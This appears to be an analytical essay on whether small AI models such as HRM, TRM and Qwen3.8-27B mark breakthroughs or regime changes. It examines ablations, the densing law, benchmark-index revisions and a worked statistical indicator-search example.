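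HRM's score was real, but its apparent lead over o3-mini, which was part of the surprise, was an anomaly produced by comparing scores from different tests. HRM scored 40.3% on public puzzles, while o3-mini's 34.5% came from the official leaderboard, for which ARC Prize tests commercial models on hidden puzzles. On hidden puzzles, the difference between the two is within the margin of error, which is several points for 100 puzzles.

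The team then took the model apart and measured each version on the public puzzles.

| Change to HRM | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with one Transformer of the same size | Falls by up to about 5 points |
| Train with one round instead of eight | Falls by about half |
| Train with two rounds instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Train only on the puzzles used in the test | Falls from 41% to 31% |
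| Use 300 variants of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Hardly changes |
| Use 30 variants | Falls by about 4% |

The two-speed hierarchy that gives the model its name contributed little. The repeated rounds contributed most, mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but run with only one at test time beat a model trained with one round by more than 15 points.

The repeated rounds also account for most of HRM's reported advantage over a Transformer of the same size. Wang and colleagues reported scores of 40.3% for HRM and 21.0% for the Transformer, but the comparison is misleading because they had added the hierarchy and the repeated rounds together. Jolicoeur-Martineau, citing the ARC Prize analysis, gives scores of 19% for a single supervised round, 35.7% for a Transformer inside the full loop, and 39.0% for HRM.

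The ablation that removed the extra training puzzles shows how HRM solves ARC-AGI. When it answers, the model receives only the test grid and a label identifying the puzzle, not the puzzle's example pairs. It must have learned the rule for that label during training, so it has to be trained on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt that puzzle. This is why the hidden test took over nine hours and cost $1.48 a puzzle.

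The network learned each rule from the examples and then applied it to a grid it had not seen. The answers to the test grids were never in the training data, so Kellogg's conclusion from the analysis, that the model mostly memorised answers, goes too far. But the network learned a few hundred separate rules, which is a long way from general reasoning.

No regression could have found any of this in August 2025, when the series of small-model scores ended at HRM. The ablations also lead to a testable prediction. If the rounds matter and the hierarchy does not, a simpler network that keeps the rounds should do as well.

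Several groups have since tested this. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module, doubled the size of the fast one and trained the resulting model on Sudoku. It did as well as the original or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, also found that a plain Transformer applied repeatedly slightly beat HRM on Sudoku, while networks that made a single pass did much worse. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared one shared module with two separate ones at the same total size on five kinds of puzzle, and neither was consistently better.

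### The Tiny Recursive Model

The strongest test of the prediction was the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI lab in Montreal published in October 2025. TRM has about 7 million parameters and uses one two-layer network instead of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two four-layer networks. Jolicoeur-Martineau reinterprets the slow state as the current draft of the answer and the fast state as working notes. The network revises the notes six times, then the draft once.

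The version with attention, which lets each cell of the grid use information from every other cell, solved 74.7% of the Sudokus, 85.3% of the mazes, 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2. A version without attention solved 87.4% of the Sudokus but none of the mazes.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed one feature of the best Sudoku version at a time.

| Version | Sudoku-Extreme, % solved |
|---|---|
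| TRM without attention | 87.4 |
| Two separate networks instead of one | 82.4 |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer revisions | 79.5 |
| With attention | 74.7 |
| HRM's shortcut for training | 56.5 |
| HRM itself | 55.0 |

The shortcut saves memory by correcting only the last two of the network's six updates in each round. Restoring it in TRM removes nearly all of TRM's advantage over HRM. But the losses in the table cannot be added up, since they total 56.5 points and TRM is only 32 points ahead of HRM. Each ablation measures what a part contributes while all the others are in place, so two parts that depend on each other both look essential. The same applies to ARC Prize's figures.

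On ARC-AGI-1, TRM's gain over HRM was only 4.3 points, and on 400 puzzles two equally good models could easily differ by that much. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original work left unclear how much of the score comes from the architecture and how much from extra test-time computation or task-specific priors. Still, TRM shows that the gain from repeated refinement held up with a different team and a model a quarter the size, so on this kind of puzzle it was at least a one-off breakthrough. ARC Prize gave TRM first place among the papers in its 2025 competition.

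### Reasoning or guessing

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can solve extremely hard Sudoku puzzles but fail one with a single empty cell. It had trained only on very hard puzzles and had never learned to stop changing a nearly finished grid. On very easy puzzles, it kept its answer stable only about 75% of the time.

Ren and Liu also looked at how the error changes from round to round. In a single puzzle, it usually stays flat for several rounds and then drops to zero at once. The drops come at different rounds in different puzzles, so the average over many puzzles falls smoothly, which looks like gradual reasoning. An analyst who saw only the average would choose a trend indicator instead of a step indicator. Ren and Liu argue that each round works more like a fresh guess.

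If so, more guesses should help. Adding easier puzzles to the training data raised the score from 55.0% to 59.9% and fixed the failures on simple grids. When Ren and Liu also combined guesses from altered versions of each puzzle and from several snapshots of the model, the score rose to 96.9%. Sudoku results went from 55% to 97% in about seven months. That looks fast, but only 3 points are left to gain, and the last jump came partly from using more computation on each puzzle.

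### BDH-CQ learns a puzzle from its examples

HRM and TRM both need training on a puzzle's examples before they can attempt it. In August 2026, the AI company Pathway removed this limitation with a 150-million-parameter model, described in *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026). The model reads a new puzzle's example pairs one after another and stores what they have in common in a memory state. It then refines an answer internally, without writing out any reasoning, and its parameters stay fixed throughout. The training data contained many ARC-style puzzles but none from the evaluation set.

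BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, fewer than HRM or TRM did, but under a stricter condition. The headline result was its cost, which Engdahl and colleagues put at $0.0007 a puzzle. TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* presented this as proof that AI need not "think out loud" to be smart.

Parts of this comparison are lopsided too. The 11-fold saving is relative to the cheapest setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2%. Luna's cost is the price customers pay, but BDH-CQ's is the estimated cost of renting the hardware. When Engdahl and colleagues compared effort settings, the run that scored 29.5% cost $0.0027 a puzzle, which would reduce the saving to about threefold. BDH-CQ also appears to be about 2,000 times cheaper than HRM, but HRM's $1.48 includes training.

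Outside confirmation is weaker than for HRM. The independent audit reproduced the 29.5%, but the auditors are co-authors of the paper and had no access to the model's parameters. Details of the architecture and training recipe remain secret, so nobody else can run the ablations that settled the questions about HRM. In the team's own tests, the model sorted up to five bars by height almost perfectly but managed eight bars in only 1 of 24 cases. It could move a pattern and could sometimes swap two of its colours, but never did both together.

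### Large models on the same tests

When Wang and colleagues announced HRM, their comparison with o3-mini made small networks look competitive. That comparison was out of date by autumn 2025. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists xAI's Grok 4 at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, well above both HRM and TRM. *ARC-AGI and Small Models* puts the largest models at 70% to 80% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, when small networks were still in single digits. The best scores have risen since.

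Some papers still use the old baselines. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), published in October, cites DeepSeek-R1 at 15.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 28.6% to show that language models struggle on ARC-AGI-1. A small model will seem to have started a new era as long as it is compared with language model scores from early 2025.

HRM and TRM do not show a regime change on ARC-AGI. The small networks made one large gain and then a small one, while the large models pulled ahead. The small networks' advantages are now their size and lower cost, though the cost figures depend on which expenses each team counts.

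### From puzzles to language

For HRM to mark a regime change in AI generally, it would have to work on ordinary language. *Stream Recursion Model (SRM)* (2026) reports that the original HRM failed on language datasets, and that a modified version performed about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Sapient had more success with its own redesign. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 16 chips in 46 hours, for about $1,500. The model kept the two speeds but dropped the learned stopping signal. The team also changed the training method. Most language models learn to predict every word of ordinary text, but HRM-Text trained only on questions with answers, learned to predict only the answers, and could process the whole question at once.

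The team separated these changes by training models with the same amount of computation. The table gives scores on MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

| Model with 1 billion parameters | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, predicting questions and answers | 40.6 | 48.4 |
| Transformer, predicting answers only | 47.7 | 69.8 |
| Transformer, also taking in the whole question at once | 53.2 | 75.1 |
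| HRM, with the same training | 60.7 | 84.5 |

About 60% of the gain on MMLU and nearly three quarters of the gain on GSM8K came from the training method, which any Transformer can use. The architecture added 7.6 points on MMLU and 9.5 on GSM8K. HRM-Text led a Transformer three times its size, trained with about the same computation, by 4 points on MMLU and 9 on GSM8K. That is a useful improvement, but far smaller than suggested by the headline claim that HRM-Text rivals models trained with 96 to 432 times as much computation. Those models were trained on general text, while HRM-Text was trained on material much closer to the tests. Some of that material came from existing reasoning models, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to train them.

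The results seem reproducible. Huang (2026) reported retraining the model in about 38 hours and matching the published scores. *LoopVL* (2026) used the open code and data to train a separate language model as the basis for one that also handles images.

The role of the hierarchy in language models is still unsettled. In Sapient's tests, a version that shared one module between the two speeds was unstable at 1 billion parameters, and at 0.6 billion it needed twice the computation for similar scores. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) added only a second state and the two-speed schedule, keeping the size, number of passes and training budget fixed, and found no consistent benefit. But that experiment also used a shared module, and the researchers are still evaluating a variant with separate modules, as in HRM-Text.

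## Small language models that match much larger ones

Small puzzle solvers such as HRM soon fell behind the large models, but small general-purpose language models have stayed closer to them. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and scored within a point of GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size. Small models were already improving quickly, so this result is surprising only to the extent that it exceeds that trend.

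### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, describe the trend with a quantity they call capability density:

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. If a model with 3 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 12/3, or 4.

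To estimate effective sizes, the team trained a family of small reference models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its amount of training text D:

loss = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

An S-shaped curve then converts loss into a test score. Running both formulas backwards, with D fixed at a trillion tokens (pieces of text), converts any score into an effective model size. The largest of these reference models had 0.8 billion parameters, so effective sizes in the tens of billions are extrapolations.

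Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open models on five benchmarks. The logarithm of the highest density rose by about 0.007 a day, doubling the density every 99 days, or 3.3 months. The fitted line explained 93% of the variation (R² = 0.93). The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives that version's doubling time as 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, a model needs about an eleventh of the parameters to reach the same score a year later.

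The high R² is weak evidence that the pace was constant, because almost any steadily rising series of maximums fits a straight line well. Xiao and colleagues report that density grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT. They took the break date from that event instead of searching for it. They also warn that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models.

The closest thing to an update for 2026 comes from the industry analyst AIMultiple, which uses its own definition of density. Its index rose 55% in 2024, 362% in 2025 and 105% in 2026 up to October. AIMultiple switched to harder benchmarks in 2025, and on the older ones density rose by only 48% that year. The older benchmarks may have been too easy by then to show the full gain, so it is unclear from these figures whether the pace changed.

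### Facts need parameters

The trend does not extend to factual recall. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked language models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. A model can't work out a fact such as the founding year of a small university, so it has to store it. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

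Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They rejected Li's size estimates for proprietary commercial models, but the flat trend appeared in every variation they tried. They point out that this trend does not refute the densing law in general, which was never meant to cover factual recall. They also call the original densing paper "very suspect", without giving reasons.

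A small model can match a large one on average while knowing much less. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5 at medium effort the same overall score of 42 in *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). On a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, Qwen3.5-27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10.

### A baseline from one family of models

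Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. The simplest baseline on this index is a single family of models released at nearly the same time. The table combines the Qwen3.5 scores from that post with those in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026).

| Parameters (billions) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score, early 2026 | 9 | 16 | 27 | 32 | 42 |

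A line fitted to these scores rises by about 6.6 points for each doubling of size, and the scores scatter around it by about 2 points. The true effect of size is probably larger, because the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions each wrote over 200 million tokens during the tests, while the 27-billion-parameter version wrote 98 million.

The same index gives a rough check on the densing law. Google's Gemma 3 scored 10 in March 2025, and about a year later Gemma 4 31B scored 32 with its reasoning switched off. A gain of 22 points corresponds to 3.3 doublings of size, so density doubled about every four months. This estimate is close to the published rate, though it rests on two models from one company.

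### Qwen3.8-27B

GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026), and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 in August. These scores are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis updated the index in between. Willison (*Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026) compared the two models on the same version and put Qwen one point behind GLM-5.2, but still called Qwen "a truly astonishing model".

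Its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 38 on that version, so Alibaba gained 14 points at the same size. Qwen3.6 came out between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, which were released less than six months apart, so the densing trend predicts a gain of at most about 10 points. Qwen3.8 was therefore at least 4 points above the trend, or about 2 sigma, if the baseline from the Qwen3.5 family still holds.

The score also depends on how much text the model writes before it answers, which users can adjust by choosing an effort level. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* with older Artificial Analysis figures that the vendor Qubrid republished.

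| Effort | Score, August index | Tokens (millions) | Score, version 5 | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 35 | 26 | 10 | 37.5 |
| Low | | | 16 | 77.3 |
| Medium | 44 | 75 | 18 | 89.3 |
| Highest | 52 | 160 | 20 | 128 |

Each doubling of the tokens used adds about 6.5 points on the August index and 5.6 on version 5. In August, the median open model of similar size used 43 million tokens and scored 9. Qwen would have scored about 39 with that many tokens, so its higher token use explains roughly 13 points of its 43-point lead over the median, and something else must explain the other 30.

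Verbosity doesn't explain Qwen's near-tie with GLM-5.2, which wrote 140 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (max)*. The size gap is also smaller in practice, because GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen uses all 27 billion. Multiplying active parameters by tokens suggests that Qwen needed about three quarters as much computation as GLM-5.2 to finish the tests, though it has only 1/28 as many parameters.

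The two models also have similar total scores but different strengths. Both solved nearly 80% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Qwen 5.4%.

### Small by which count?

Whether a mixture-of-experts model is small depends on whether the analyst counts its active or total parameters. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines announced in November 2026, has 17 billion active parameters and 594 billion in total, so Artificial Analysis would class it as large based on the total. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives it 31 points on version 5, 18 more than its predecessor, and reports that it uses about four times as many tokens per task as that model.

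If Inkling responds to extra tokens as Qwen does, the fourfold increase would account for about 11 of the 18 points. Some of the gain also comes from answering fewer questions on the factual test, where the model attempted 53% instead of 77%. Accuracy barely changed, but the rate of false answers fell from 61% to 27%. Under Artificial Analysis' weights, that fall adds about 1.7 points. The largest single contribution, about 4.6 points, came from simulated office projects, whose test tasks Artificial Analysis keeps private.

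The ranking of MiniCPM5-15B also depends on how its parameters are counted. The model comes from OpenBMB, a group co-founded by the Tsinghua laboratory and the company behind the densing law. It has 15 billion parameters, 2.77 billion of them active, and scored 11 in December. Artificial Analysis (2026) presents this as a record for open models that use fewer than 4 billion parameters per token. The score is ordinary by total parameters, since 11 is the median for open models with 4 to 40 billion.

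Which parameter count to use depends on the question. Active parameters largely determine the computation per token, and total parameters determine how much memory the model needs. Li found that total size predicts factual knowledge better than active size does, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. An analyst should choose one measure before looking at the surprising model, because switching afterwards can create an outlier or remove one.

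### Borrowed skill, familiar tests and new rulers

Developers often use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A good score may then be real but depend on the larger model, and further gains will come only as fast as better large models appear. A research group that abandoned large models because of such a result would lose the source of its progress. Xiao and colleagues found that distilled and pruned models (ones with parameters removed) usually had lower density than the originals, so distillation does not automatically produce an outlier. Li suggests detecting shared origins by checking whether two models give the same wrong answers to questions about rare facts.

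Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, or the questions may leak into the training data. To limit this, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private tests to 40% in September and dropped GPQA, a science test that the best models had nearly mastered. Qwen3.8 solved 79.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 5.6% of version 4.0. That drop alone doesn't prove targeted training, because the newer tasks are hard for other models too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort solved 30% of them. A model whose score fell much further than its rivals' scores would be more suspicious, but an analyst can check this only by testing the rivals on both versions.

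Changes to the index can hide progress or make a model appear to get much worse. GLM-5.2 beat GLM-5.1 by 11 points on the June version, 51 to 40, but a chart of published scores shows no gain because GLM-5.1 had scored 51 in April. Qwen3.8's score fell from 52 to 20 without any change to the model. A fixed conversion factor can't correct for this, because raising effort from medium to highest adds 8 points on the August index and 2 on version 5. Raschka, who republishes the index in an online gallery, checks the version of each score before updating to avoid mixing old results with new ones.

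### A saturation search on invented models

An indicator search can handle several of these problems together. Suppose a group has scores for 16 models, one released each month, all on the same version of a test. It starts from a baseline with size and date:

expected score = a + b·log2(size) + c·month

For the first 12 models, the residuals (actual minus expected score) are 1, −2, 0, 3, −1, −3, 2, 0, −2, 1, 3 and −2, so sigma is about 2. Model 13 is 10 points above the line. The group adds an impulse indicator for each model and a step indicator for each release month after the first, for a total of 31 candidates. At the 1% level, three such searches would keep about one indicator by chance.

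On the day model 13 comes out, its impulse and step indicators are the same variable, so the group can't tell a one-off breakthrough from a regime change until other models come out. The table shows three ways the next three months could go. The t-statistics are based on a known effect of size and a re-estimated date trend.

| Residuals of models 13 to 16 | What the search keeps | What it means for research plans |
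|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, −1, 2 | One impulse (t = 4.6). A step reaches only 1.4 | An anomaly, or a gain that nobody else has copied. Retest the model and take it apart, but keep the plan |
| 10, 9, 11, 8 | One step (t = 5.5) | A one-off breakthrough that has spread. Adopt the method and raise the baseline for the large model |
| 10, 13, 19, 22 | Two steps up, at models 13 and 15 (t = 5.5 and 4.1) | A faster pace, which may still be a surge. Reconsider the large model, since the gap to the old line keeps growing |

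In the last row, the steps approximate a gradual trend. Replacing the second step with a trend indicator improves the fit without adding terms, and the trend indicator has a t-statistic of 4.6.

The group should run the search and estimate the baseline together. If it first fits a date trend to all 16 models and then examines the residuals, the late models pull the trend line up. In the middle row, the average residual of the last four models would shrink from 9.5 to about 3, and the breakthrough would look like modest chance variation.

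The baseline should also include tokens, for example as d·log2(tokens). If each doubling adds 5.6 points, a model that writes four times as much as usual gains about 11 points, which would explain all of model 13's unexpected gain. A term for the test version is harder to add. If every model up to month 12 was scored only on the old version and every later model only on the new one, the version term is identical to the step at month 13, and the data cannot separate the effect of the new test from a breakthrough. Testing a few of the old models on the new version solves this.

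### After Qwen3.8-27B

The real series is shorter than the invented one, but several models have followed Qwen3.8-27B, which scores 20 on version 5 of the index. Nanbeige4.3-33B matched that score on 5 November, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini matched it on 20 November. 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a score of 25 for Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 4 December. That is 2 points above Ling-3.2-air, which has 124 billion parameters.

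Two other developers matched Qwen3.8's score within about three months, so its result was probably not a fluke. But neither beat it, and the old trend kept rising in the meantime. Doubling a model's size adds an estimated 4 points or so on version 5, given that Qwen3.8's effort settings span 10 points on that version and 17 on the August index. If density doubles every 3.5 months from Qwen3.8's level, the expected scores are about 24 for Nanbeige4.3, 25 for Inkling 2 Mini and 25 or 26 for Qwen4.

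Qwen4 is on that line, and the other two are 4 or 5 points below it. The line from before Qwen3.8 is perhaps 2 or 3 points lower. Qwen4 is about 2 points above this older line, which is within the usual scatter, and the others are slightly below it. So far, no small model released in 2026 has been followed by a run of models above the old line, at least when models are compared by total parameters.

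Counting active parameters gives a better candidate for a regime change. Qwen4 uses about 3 billion per token, a ninth as many as Qwen3.8, but scores 5 points higher. In the Qwen3.5 generation, the version with 3 billion active parameters had scored 5 points below the one with 27 billion. Inkling 2 Mini and MiniCPM5 also set records for their active size, all within two weeks of Qwen4. But in April, Artificial Analysis wrote that the class of models with 3 to 4 billion active parameters had not existed a year earlier. Progress in a new class is often fast at first because developers are still bringing over methods that already work elsewhere, as contributors did in the early months of the NanoGPT speedrun.
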